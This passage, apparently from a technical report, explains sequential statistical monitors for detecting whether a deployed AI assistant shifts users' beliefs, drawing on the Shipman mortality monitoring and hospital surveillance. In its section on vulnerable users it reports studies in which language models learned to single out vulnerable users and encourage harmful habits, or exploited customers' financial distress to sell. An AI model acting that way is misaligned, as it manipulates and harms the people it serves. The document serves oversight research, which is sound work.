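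The guarantee applies to the average loss over all possible data. It doesn't mean that decisions made at an e-value of 140 are wrong one time in 140, and Grünwald warns against reading it that way.

The bound of ℓ on the average loss also covers only a single decision based on the gambler's wealth at that moment, not a monitor that escalates in steps. If the operator investigates when wealth first passes 20, withdraws the model at 100 and makes an accusation at 500, the strongest action taken depends on the highest wealth so far. One divided by that peak is a p-value, so the average loss can again rise to 2.6ℓ, or to 3ℓ if the losses from every step add up. The operator can prevent this by giving each step a share of ℓ in advance. With three equal shares, every threshold triples.

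### The doctors flagged after Harold Shipman

Britain has already tried to catch a rare and serious harm by monitoring averages. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. He was caught only because of a badly forged will, according to Spiegelhalter's *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (2011). The public inquiry that followed commissioned a team at Imperial College London to find out whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

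The team used CUSUM charts, which are closely related to Wald's test. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratios for "too many deaths" against "the expected number", and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A total of 3 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 since the last reset, and a total of 5 to about 150.

*Following Shipman* (2003) reports results for 1,009 doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. With the charts set to detect a rise of two standard deviations in mortality, 33 doctors (3.3%), including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The team put the chance of detection at 97% and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

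*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) gives the number of flagged doctors as 12. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) shows that the figures of 33 and 12 come from different settings of the same system. Charts set to detect a rise of four standard deviations flagged 11 doctors besides Shipman. So one flagged doctor in 12 was a murderer at this setting, compared with one in 33 at the other. Shipman did not have the most extreme result, although he murdered at least 142 patients during those years.

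Most of the other alarms were probably not false in the statistical sense, because the death rates really were high. Billett and colleagues investigated five of the 11 doctors, all in West Sussex. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients died at between 1.45 and 2.39 times the local rate. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor practice. More than a third of the deaths among the five doctors' patients had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The doctors with the most nursing-home deaths also had the highest death rates (correlation 0.95). The rates were probably high because these doctors looked after many people who were already near the end of their lives.

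The investigation almost raised a new suspicion, because in 39 cases neither reviewer would have signed the death certificate on the basis of the notes, and these deaths seemed to differ from the rest in worrying ways. The difference turned out to reflect poor record-keeping. Billett and colleagues describe the investigation, which covered only five doctors, as time-consuming and costly.

Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into a hospital where a nurse was convicted of murdering babies, discusses the 12 doctors again. It notes that the alarm alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. But it would have come about 18 months before anybody raised concerns, and the usual innocent explanation would have failed in his case.

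In 2004, British patients began to register with a practice instead of an individual doctor. This made monitoring harder, because a murderer's excess deaths are counted together with the deaths of colleagues' patients. Researchers tested this by simulating 405,000 patients in 75 practices, with death rates modelled on Scottish records. They added five or ten murders a year to one practice and ran the charts for three years. They also applied the charts to 998 real Scottish practices to see how many would need investigating. The table gives the results for deaths outside institutions, with the murderer in a practice whose death rate was otherwise fairly low.

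| Chart | Chance of detecting five murders a year | Real practices flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 44% | 282 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 27% | 169 |
| Comparison with other practices, 95% limits | 8% | 31 |
| Comparison with other practices, 99.9% limits | 0.4% | 2 |

None of these settings is satisfactory. The most sensitive chart flagged more than a quarter of real practices and still missed the murderer more than half the time. The same chart would have detected the murderer 96% of the time in a practice whose death rate was already fairly high, so detection depended heavily on where the murderer worked. The CUSUM charts did better with ten murders a year, but at that rate 30 people would die in three years.

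### A better result in hospitals

English hospitals are a more encouraging precedent, because the regulator used alarms to prompt questions rather than to find murderers. Its system could run about 200,000 CUSUM charts, covering different groups of patients in 160 hospital trusts. Spiegelhalter reports that keeping false positives below 10% of all signals generally required a p-value threshold near 0.001, so the designers fixed it there. This is close to the earlier example, in which a 0.1% limit left 11% of alarms false. Even so, staff checked every alert for data errors before contacting a hospital. They pursued 42 of the 85 alerts in the year to July 2008.

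Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed up alerts from a related system run by Imperial College. Among 154 alerts the regulator pursued, hospitals found care that could be improved in 69%, and failings that might have affected patients in 25%. These figures may make the system look better than it is, since the hospitals investigated themselves and there were no matching reviews of hospitals without alerts. A typical review covered 24 patients' notes, and that many notes from any hospital might reveal something to improve. The reviews took a year on average.

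An older English inspection programme had a better design. It inspected the trusts that looked riskiest in the data and also some chosen at random. Inspectors rejected 26% of the risky trusts' claims to meet a standard, compared with 13% in the random group. The data were therefore useful, but checking the same number of claims at random would have led to about half as many rejections.

An innocent explanation for an alarm can also be wrong. The Mid Staffordshire trust repeatedly set off alarms from mid-2007 and kept attributing them to how it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality and a long list of failures.

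### What carries over to AI

An AI operator should expect some alarms to have harmless causes, just as a doctor's patients may die at a high rate because many of them live in nursing homes. For example, users' average beliefs may drift because the AI gives them honest information. Pooling topics in one test can also hide drift in a single topic, just as pooling deaths across a medical practice can hide the excess deaths among a murderous doctor's patients.

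In some ways the operator's task is much easier than monitoring doctors. The operator can randomly assign users to assistants, which nobody can do with patients and doctors to compare death rates. The service in the running example collects 2,000 answers a day, compared with perhaps a few dozen deaths a year among a family doctor's patients, and it can retest a suspicious result on new users within weeks. Investigators can also put the same question to a model thousands of times.

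Monitoring AI users' beliefs is harder in other ways. Survey answers are noisy, while deaths are easy to record. An unexplained excess of deaths is also clearly bad, whereas a change in users' views on the minimum wage may be harmless or even an improvement. Finally, Shipman did not compile the mortality statistics, but an AI operator collects the data on its own product and decides who may see them. An outside auditor therefore has to check the data as well as the threshold.

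### Look closer, restrict, accuse

An investigation, a restriction and an accusation should each have their own threshold because their costs differ so much. The table applies the cost formula to the 1,000 streams, of which one in a hundred drifts. The costs are invented and are measured in multiples of the cost of one miss. The thresholds are rounded, and the waits assume a one-point drift and a comparison group.

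| Response | Cost if there is no drift | Threshold | False alarms in 990 streams, at most | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look closer | 0.2 | 20 | 50 | 6 days |
| Restrict | 1 | 100 | 10 | 9 days |
| Accuse | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 13 days |

Across all the streams, false alarms at each level could do about as much harm as ten misses, so false alarms at all three levels could do as much harm as about thirty. To bring that total down to ten, the operator would raise the thresholds to 60, 300 and 3,000, which would lengthen each wait by only about two days.

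Looking closer means checking the data and reading transcripts, without telling the public. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, recommend that early internal alerts be over-sensitive, like a medical screening test, as long as there are enough people to follow them up. They applied Wald's test to heart surgery in Massachusetts over 83 hospital-years. The test found all five cases in which the state had declared a hospital's death rate too high, and raised one false alarm. The state's public report on the first of these cases appeared at least two years after the operations, so a confidential alert could have warned the hospital much earlier. The comparison shows only that the test agreed with the state's statistics, not that the hospitals' care was poor.

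The operator should also review a few randomly chosen streams that have raised no alarm. If reviewers find slanted answers in these as often as in the streams that raised alarms, the slant probably doesn't explain the alarms.

Restrictions should be easy to reverse. The operator could postpone an update, or send only conversations about the affected topic to an earlier model. A narrow restriction imposed by mistake does less harm than a mistaken full rollback, so it can have a lower threshold.

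An accusation is hard to take back, so it should rest on new data. Vaccine regulators face a similar choice. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes rapid checks that use a sequential test to look for possible harms early, with limited control for other differences between people. The review recommends following these checks with a large, well-designed study.

For an AI service, collecting new data need not take much longer. At a threshold of 20, the monitor produces up to 50 false alarms and 8 true ones. If the auditor then starts a second test at one dollar, with new users and different wording for the question, a threshold of 62 is enough. It would let through at most 0.8 of the false alarms on average, which is as bad as eight misses, and only eight real drifts are left to miss. For a one-point drift, the two tests take about 14 days in total, compared with 13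 for a single test with a threshold of 1,000. The extra day protects the auditor against a fault in the original question or sample, which could lead to a mistaken accusation if the auditor relied on the single test.

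## Monitoring for changes over a long deployment

An assistant can be harmless at launch and begin to shift beliefs a year later, after an update or after a different kind of user arrives. The betting test keeps its guarantee for as long as it runs. But a test that started at launch reacts slowly to a later shift, because the gambler loses money while there is no shift to detect.

In the running example without a comparison group, a bet tuned to a one-point drift lowers the logarithm of wealth by about 0.001 per conversation when beliefs are stable. After 10,000 quiet conversations, or five days, the logarithm has typically fallen by about 10, and the starting dollar has shrunk to a few thousandths of a cent. If a one-point drift begins then, wealth recovers only as fast as it fell, so the gambler needs 10,000 conversations to get back to one dollar and another 2,900 to reach $20. Detection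 therefore takes about 12,900 conversations instead of 2,900. After a quiet year, detection takes a little over a year. Adaptive bets don't help much, because they rely on an average over the whole history, which also reacts slowly.

### Two ways to restart the bet

Statisticians call the search for a change at an unknown time change detection. One of its earliest tools, according to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), is the Shewhart chart from factory quality control, which compares each new observation with a fixed limit and ignores the earlier ones. Small changes call for a method that accumulates evidence, such as the CUSUM charts from the Shipman inquiry. In betting terms, a CUSUM monitor tops the gambler up to one dollar whenever wealth has fallen below that:

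new value = factor × max(old value, 1)

The factor is the amount by which the latest bet multiplies wealth. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure instead adds a fresh dollar before every bet and lets all the money ride:

new value = factor × (old value + 1)

The Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM values both start at zero. Suppose a new gambler starts betting at each possible moment. The Shiryaev-Roberts value is the total wealth of all the gamblers, and the CUSUM value is the wealth of the richest one. In this invented run, the operator updates both values once a day, and a drift begins on day 4.

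| Day | Factor | Test from launch | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.03 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.24 | 40 | 61 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.4 | 400 | 624 |

The launch test has barely recovered its first dollar by day 6, when the other two have strong evidence of a change.

### How often false alarms come

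Neither restarting method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%, because a new gambler starts every day and one will eventually win enough by chance to raise one. The usual replacement for this guarantee is the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing changes.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) show in *E-detectors* how to guarantee a minimum average run length without knowing the distribution of the data. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic whose expected value at any stopping time, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations so far. The Shiryaev-Roberts value has this property because the gamblers put in one dollar per observation and play fair games, so on average they can't hold more than they put in. The CUSUM value is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts value, so it has the property too.

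To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the operator updates after every conversation and raises the alarm at $1,000,000. The gamblers hold at least that much at the alarm. On average, they can't hold more than they have put in, which is one dollar per conversation. The average number of conversations before a false alarm is therefore at least a million. If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, the average wait is infinite and the claim still holds. In the daily run above, a threshold of 500 would guarantee an average of at least 500 days before a false alarm, which is also a million conversations. At that threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts monitor would have raised its alarm on day 6, and the CUSUM monitor would not yet have raised one.

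Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points, and set the threshold at 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

### How long detection takes

Shin and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the delay. If the drift is steady, a Shiryaev-Roberts monitor takes no longer on average than a single new gambler would take to turn one dollar into the threshold amount. For a one-point drift and a threshold of $1,000,000, that is

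2 × 484 × log(1,000,000) ≈ 13,400 conversations

or about a week. The real average is less than half of this, about 6,200 conversations if changes roughly follow a bell curve. The gamblers who start in the first thousand or so conversations after the change all win together, so each has to multiply a dollar only about a thousandfold.

The table compares monitors that each give an average of one false alarm per million conversations, which is one every 500 days. It assumes normally distributed data, no comparison group, a bet tuned to the true drift, and a drift that begins when the monitor has accumulated no evidence.

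| Monitor | Wait for a 1-point drift | Wait for a 0.3-point drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shewhart chart of daily averages | 5 days | 86 days |
| CUSUM, threshold fitted to the known distribution | 2.9 days | 19 days |
| Shiryaev-Roberts, threshold of $1,000,000 | 3.1 days | 22 days |

With a comparison group, the Shiryaev-Roberts monitor needs about 10 days for a one-point drift.

CUSUM does slightly better here only because its threshold is about $1,000. To set it that low, the operator has to know the distribution of belief changes when nothing is wrong. If the operator doesn't know it, Shin and colleagues see no reasonable choice except the same $1,000,000, and at equal thresholds the Shiryaev-Roberts monitor is never slower. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) finds that CUSUM is faster in the worst case and Shiryaev-Roberts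 is faster for changes that come late, after many restarts. A chatbot operator rarely knows the distribution and mostly worries about late changes, so Shiryaev-Roberts seems the better default.

### Never, or once in a million

"At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm" and "one false alarm per million conversations on average" are very different promises. A Shiryaev-Roberts monitor on a harmless assistant is practically certain to raise a false alarm in the end. Over ten years at 2,000 conversations a day, it could raise about seven. (A thousand such streams could produce two a day.)

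An operator can keep the stricter promise and still restart. Shin and colleagues point out that the gamblers' starting stakes need only add up to one dollar or less. For example, the gambler who starts on day n could get 1/(n × (n + 1)) dollars, with the alarm at a total of $20. Later gamblers then start with less money, so later drifts take longer to detect. Detecting a one-point drift takes up to about 14,300 conversations if it begins after a year, and up to 18,800 if it begins after ten years. That is two to three times the 6,200 that the ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts monitor needs, but far fewer than the launch test needs. The stricter version suits an alarm that could lead to an accusation. If an alarm only leads someone to read transcripts, one false alarm every 500 days is probably tolerable.

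A monitor can also have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm at the first conversation half the time, and otherwise after two million conversations, has an average run length of a million. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that no e-detector can behave this way. With a threshold of $1,000,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first t conversations is at most t divided by a million, so it is at most 6% in the first month. The bound also holds if an auditor decides along the way how long to watch, with t replaced by the expected number of conversations.

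The "universality" in the title refers to the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this bound for every such auditor is the threshold rule of some e-detector. An operator who wants this protection therefore needs to consider only e-detectors. Giving up the protection would help only with changes at the very start. In one of Ramdas's examples, a chart with an average run length of 100 observations catches an immediate shift of one standard deviation at the first observation 39% of the time, while no e-detector with the same guarantee can exceed about 9%. The chart is slower than an e-detector to catch later changes, with a worst-case average delay of 11.5 observations against 10.8.

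The guarantee runs from the start of monitoring and does not reset each day. If the Shiryaev-Roberts total has reached $900,000, the guarantee covers only another 100,000 conversations on average. Ramdas also shows that the guarantee can be measured in samples instead of days, which matters if the operator surveys 2,000 users a day in one month and 500 a day in the next.

### News, elections and seasons

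All these monitors detect a change in the data, whatever caused it. An election campaign or the start of the school year can shift users' answers while the assistant stays the same. An operator without a comparison group has to define normal behaviour from past data. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to this case by estimating the baseline from a calibration set collected before monitoring starts. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, although 30 observations were enough in the paper's experiments on text and images. Thirty would be far too few for beliefs, because the average change among 30 users has a standard error of about four points and the operator is looking for a drift of one point. Even a perfect baseline from March is a poor guide to normal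 behaviour in October, when an election may be under way.

A comparison group that answers on the same days solves most of this. Zhou and colleagues note that paired streams make the bets easier to design, but that a newly deployed system often has no parallel stream of unaffected data. A chatbot company can create one by assigning users at random. News that moves both groups still adds noise to the coin-flip bet. If a scandal shifts everyone by ten points, the variance rises from 484 to 584 and detection takes about a fifth longer, unless the operator predicts the shift and subtracts it.

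*Which Loans, Not How Many* removes a common shift more completely. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and far more loans are paid off early than a risk model predicted. The bank needs to know whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Suppose one of two loans was paid off early, and the model had given loan A odds 2.7 times as high as loan B's. If the model is right about the difference between the loans, the chance that it was loan A is 73%. A refinancing wave that doubles the odds for both loans leaves this figure unchanged, because the common factor cancels. If the model's scores had become half as informative, the chance would be 62%. The test therefore takes the monthly number of early repayments as given and bets only on which loans they were.

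The same method works for beliefs. Suppose 7,000 assistant users and 7,000 comparison users answer in one week, and 6,000 of them raise their rating. If the assistant makes no difference, about 3,000 of the 6,000 should be assistant users, give or take 30, so 3,100 would be strong evidence against the null. Even in a week of dramatic news, when 10,000 people might raise their rating, the expected share of assistant users would still be half. The drawback is that this version ignores how far each rating rose.

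The loan paper ran separate monitors for the overall level and for the ranking, on mortgage data from 2016 to 2025. The level monitor passed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The main ranking test, which ran from the beginning of the period without restarting, stayed below its threshold for both models. A bank with only a level monitor might have replaced a scoring model that mainly needed its average adjusted. However, a restarting version of the ranking test signaled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018, so the result for that model depended on whether the test restarted.

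Neither method removes the effect of news that changes what the assistant does. If users ask about the scandal and the assistant gives a slanted account, the two groups will differ, as they should, because the assistant contributed to the difference.

### New kinds of users

A comparison group also can't remove the effect of a change in who uses the service. Suppose the assistant moves experienced users by 0.5 points and newcomers by 3, and the share of newcomers rises from 10% to 40%. The average drift doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 points and exceeds a tolerance of one point, even though the model hasn't changed. The alarm is correct, since the service now shifts its users' beliefs more on average, but an engineer wouldn't find the cause in the latest update.

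Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to tell such cases apart in *WATCH*. Their method scores how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones, then bets that unusual cases will keep coming. A second monitor tracks only the inputs, which for a chatbot might be the user's age, topic and first rating. When the inputs shift, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. If this reweighting accounts for the change, the main monitor raises no alarm. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both monitors raise alarms, the new population probably differs too much from the old one to adjust for.

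On medical-spending data with a harmless shift in the population, the ordinary version raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted version did not. The weighted version also detected harmful changes more than three times as fast as a method that tracks errors directly, with average delays of 116 to 190 observations on three datasets. Adding Shiryaev-Roberts restarts cut the average delays to 102 to 156 observations, but with the weaker guarantee on false alarms.

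WATCH should suit a belief monitor as a diagnostic tool, but it has two limitations. First, a news story can change how users with the same age and first rating respond, so an alarm without an input shift doesn't identify the assistant as the cause. Second, Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem in a later version of the paper, and the guarantee holds only if new data doesn't depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on which values occurred. Their experiments meet this condition, but chatbot topics that trend for a few days and then disappear would not.

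### When the measuring instrument changes

Changes to the survey can also look like drift, so responses to new wording need a new stream. The risk is greater with predicted belief changes, because the company that supplies the predictor may update it without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that grade other models. The current grader keeps re-scoring a fixed set of human-graded items, and a separate betting test monitors the gap between its scores and the human grades. Changes in the product can't affect these old items, so if the gap moves, the grader must have changed. If this test and the main test both raise an alarm within a set window, the method attributes the drift to the grader. It did so in all 60 runs with a real, unannounced change of grader version. The common practice of repeating an ordinary test on recent data raised alarms in 75%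 of streams in which nothing had changed.

A belief monitor could have its predictor score a few old transcripts every day, taken from users whose actual changes in belief the operator has measured. Li warns that a test on fixed items like these must detect false drift faster than the main monitor does, or the main alarm will go off first. The transcripts therefore need frequent re-scoring.

### Restarting at model updates

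An operator most wants to catch drift caused by model updates, and it knows when those happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) stresses that an update can change behaviour far from the task that motivated it, so even a routine update is worth checking. Because the operator knows when any such drift would begin, it can start a new test with one dollar on the day of the update instead of searching over all start times. This test takes about 2,900 conversations to detect a one-point drift, against 6,200 for the Shiryaev-Roberts monitor. Each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so an operator with monthly updates should shrink the stakes over time, as in the stricter monitor above.

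In the loan paper, the ranking monitor for the yearly retrained model had no such restart. It raised an alarm during the development period, in January 2005, the month of the first retraining after monitoring began. The bank's hypothetical staff would have learned from the alarm only that a model they had deliberately changed was different.

The Shiryaev-Roberts monitor should keep running alongside the new tests because some changes have no known date. Xie lists search sources, connected tools and refusal policies among the parts of a service that can change, and an outside auditor may not hear about any of these changes. At least one monitor should also keep comparing against the original model and never restart at updates.

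### Resetting, logging and retiring

A reset can't cause a false alarm, because it sets the running value to zero and the value afterward is never higher than it would have been without the reset. But an operator who resets whenever the evidence mounts will never see an alarm, so resets can hide drift from everyone else who relies on the monitor. The written plan should list the permitted reasons for a reset in advance, and an auditor should keep a copy of the monitor that ignores resets.

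| Event | What happens to the monitor |
| --- | --- |
| Model update | Start an extra test for the new version; the old monitor continues |
| News or an election | No reset |
| New question wording, tolerance or user group | Start a new stream at zero and close the old one |
| Comparison model replaced | Run both comparison models together for a month, then start a new stream |
| Alarm | Record it, then restart at zero once the investigation has begun |

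If the operator restarts monitoring after each alarm, the limit of one false alarm per million conversations also applies to repeated alarms. For example, the third false alarm comes, on average, after at least three million conversations.

The log should contain every day's value, the date of each update, and the date and reason for each reset. A month with no detected change is informative only if readers know how large a change the monitor could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* recommends reporting that size whenever a test finds no change. For one planned analysis of 60,000 conversations, split between the assistant and a comparison group, the margin around the estimate is about 0.35 points. If the estimated difference for March is 0.1 points, the report should say that a drift of up to 0.45 points remains possible.

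An operator should retire a monitor when its question no longer makes sense, for example after a referendum has been held, or when too few people answer to detect a drift of the size that matters. The operator should announce the retirement date beforehand and publish the monitor's final value. A monitor switched off at $700,000 has raised no alarm, but its users ought to know how close it came to raising one.

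## Influence concentrated on some users or adapted to the monitor

An assistant can change a few users' beliefs a great deal, or push two groups in opposite directions, and leave the average almost where it was. A monitor that tracks only the average detects such influence late or never. Tracking smaller groups helps, but each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm, and the operator has to know which users belong to it.

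### Large shifts in small groups

Suppose an assistant raises agreement with a statement by 20 points among 2% of users and has no effect on anyone else. The average over all users rises by 0.4 points. In the running example, without a comparison group, the betting test needs about 18,000 conversations, or nine days, to detect that rise. A separate test of the affected group would need only about 20 of its members, who would appear within about the first 1,000 conversations.

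The gain from watching a group separately depends on its size. If a share p of users shifts by s points, the average shifts by only p × s, so the pooled test's wait is proportional to 1/(p × s)². A separate test has to detect the full shift of s points, but only a share p of conversations come from the group, so its wait is proportional to 1/(p × s²). The separate test is therefore faster by a factor of 1/p, which is 50 for a group of 2%. For a five-point shift in that group, the pooled test needs about 290,000 conversations and the separate test about 6,000. (For the 20-point shift, the gain is only about 18-fold, because the ideal bet would be larger than the test permits.)

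Medical trials have the same problem. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which a treatment harmed one group and had no effect on the rest. The trial used a standard stopping rule with one check at the halfway point. When the harmed group made up 10% of participants, the rule stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was as large as one standard deviation, which would be a shift of 22 points in the running example.

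### Opposite shifts that cancel

Suppose half of an assistant's users start at around 70 on some question and the other half at around 30. The assistant moves the first half up by five points and the second half down by five. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the halves grows from 40 points to 50. More surveys of the average won't reveal this, because the average hasn't moved. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also changed decisions without changing the average, but here an operator can find the change by looking at the two halves separately.

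Conversations with a chatbot have shifted real people's decisions in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, although reassuringly they moderated people's leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. Among people leaning towards a higher choice, the conversation lowered choices by 0.113 standard deviations, and among people leaning towards a lower one, it raised them by 0.103. With equal numbers in each group, the average would have fallen by only 0.005.

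The two sides' choices therefore moved closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the choices would move apart. The chatbot flattered people and offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would probably have made the same wrong prediction. A version instructed to be more sycophantic did not measurably change the gap. The experiment measured choices right after short chats, so it provides little evidence about beliefs after months of use. But it suggests that an operator should test for movement in both directions instead of assuming that a chatbot polarises its users.

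The simplest such test measures how far each user moves away from the middle of the scale. The operator records the change as it is for users who start above 50 and reverses its sign for users who start below 50, so a move from 30 to 25 counts as +5. The coin-flip bet works on these numbers as it does on ordinary changes, and with a comparison group it would detect the polarisation in the example within about 500 conversations. The comparison group is essential because regression to the mean would otherwise look like movement towards the middle.

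This test works only if the two groups differ in their first ratings. If the assistant moved men up and women down, and both had started with the same spread of opinions, the outward and inward moves would cancel too. A more general test compares the average squared change with that of the comparison group, because a five-point push in either direction raises this average. But the increase is small, from 484 to 509, and squared changes vary a great deal from user to user, so detecting it would take about 18,000 conversations if changes followed a bell curve, and probably more with real answers.

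### Evidence that models treat vulnerable users differently

Dilution matters more if assistants treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early reason to think they might. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting the model played a therapist, and some users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged habits that were bad for them. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

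Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others.

Another language model played all the users in these experiments, and the models being trained are now old. More recent work has looked at newer models and real conversations. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models pairs of customer questions that differed by one sentence, which said, for example, that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. The models had instructions from a fictional company to promote a particular option. Twelve of the 15 used customers' distress or financial strain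 to promote it. Two of the GPT models showed no significant targeting, so developers can apparently prevent it. The targeting here came from the company's instructions, not from training on feedback. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether customers would have gone along with it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm, so the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated seems to exist in practice. The study doesn't show that any model had learned to exploit it.

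A 20-point shift in a group of one in 300 users would move the overall average by only 0.07 points. The pooled test would need about 650,000 conversations to detect it, which would take nearly 11 months. A separate test of that group would take about three days, if the operator could tell which users belonged to it.

### Testing groups that the operator defines in advance

The obvious remedy is to list the groups that matter before the data arrive and run a test for each. Groups could be defined by age, country, topic or length of use. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, planned their experiments around three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in three countries, for nine combinations.

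An operator can also test one group against another. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), an auditor bets on the difference between a model's outputs for two groups, such as its estimates of credit risk. With one member of each group per bet, the factor is

1 + λ × (first group's value − second group's value)

The bet is fair if the model treats both groups alike on average. The values here would be changes in users' beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test shows whether an assistant influences pensioners more than students, but it misses a shift that affects both equally.

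Testing many groups requires a correction for false alarms, and the simplest is to divide the 5% limit by the number of groups. With 50 groups of 2% each, every group's alarm threshold rises from $20 to $1,000. In the first example, the test of the affected group would then need about 46 members instead of 20. That takes about 2,300 conversations in total, still far fewer than the 18,000 that the pooled test needs.

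Separate tests are a poor way to detect a shift that affects everyone. If all users move by one point, the pooled test raises an alarm after about 2,900 conversations. Each of the 50 separate tests would need about 6,700 members of its own group, or more than 330,000 conversations in total. Hait (2026) shows in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that, with J groups of equal size, separate guarantees make the confidence intervals at least √J times as wide as a pooled interval, and detecting a given effect takes about J times as much data. Hait recommends a pooled design if the operator needs one average for one population, and separate intervals if somebody will want results for each group or may later want to reweight the groups.

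An operator can get most of the benefit of both the pooled test and the group tests by splitting the starting dollar. The operator puts 50 cents on the pooled test, divides the rest equally among the 50 groups' tests so that each starts with one cent, and raises the alarm when the total across all the tests reaches $20. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee for the null hypothesis that the assistant moves no group upwards. To reach $20 on its own, the pooled test must multiply its stake by 40, which takes about 3,600 conversations for a one-point shift instead of 2,900. A group's test must multiply its cent by 2,000, which takes about 2,500 conversations for the 20-point shift.

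Surveying a small group more heavily also helps. The operator could make the 2% group a fifth of all surveys, so that its 20 members arrive within 100 surveys. To keep the overall average correct, it would weight each answer by the group's share of users divided by its share of surveys, which is 0.1 for this group and 1.225 for everyone else. By Hait's variance formula, the unequal weights lengthen the pooled test's wait by about a fifth.

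### Deciding which alarms to believe

The total shows only that the assistant has probably shifted somebody's beliefs. To identify which groups shifted, the operator needs a rule for the individual e-values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for p-values, to e-values. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised (counted as zero if there are none).

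The operator ranks the K streams from the largest e-value to the smallest and compares the e-value at rank r with

threshold = K / (α × r)

It then finds the lowest-ranked stream that reaches its threshold, and raises an alarm for that stream and every stream ranked above it. In this invented example with five user groups and a 5% limit, each stream's threshold is 100 divided by its rank.

| Rank | Group | E-value | Threshold | Reaches it? |
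| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Over 65 | 70 | 100 | No |
| 2 | Mentioned money worries | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | New users | 36 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | Under 25 | 8 | 25 | No |
| 5 | Paying subscribers | 0.4 | 20 | No |

The operator raises an alarm for the top three groups, including the over-65s, whose e-value is below 100, the threshold for the first rank. If the operator had divided the 5% limit by five, every group would have needed an e-value of 100, and none would have raised an alarm. The average of the five e-values is about 34, above the threshold of 20, so averaging would have raised an alarm but without naming any group.

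If the procedure raises R alarms, every stream with an alarm has an e-value of at least K / (α × R), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the share of alarms that are false, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of the unaffected streams. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the proportion of streams that are unaffected, as *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) states. If two of the five groups are unaffected and α is 5%, the limit is 2%.

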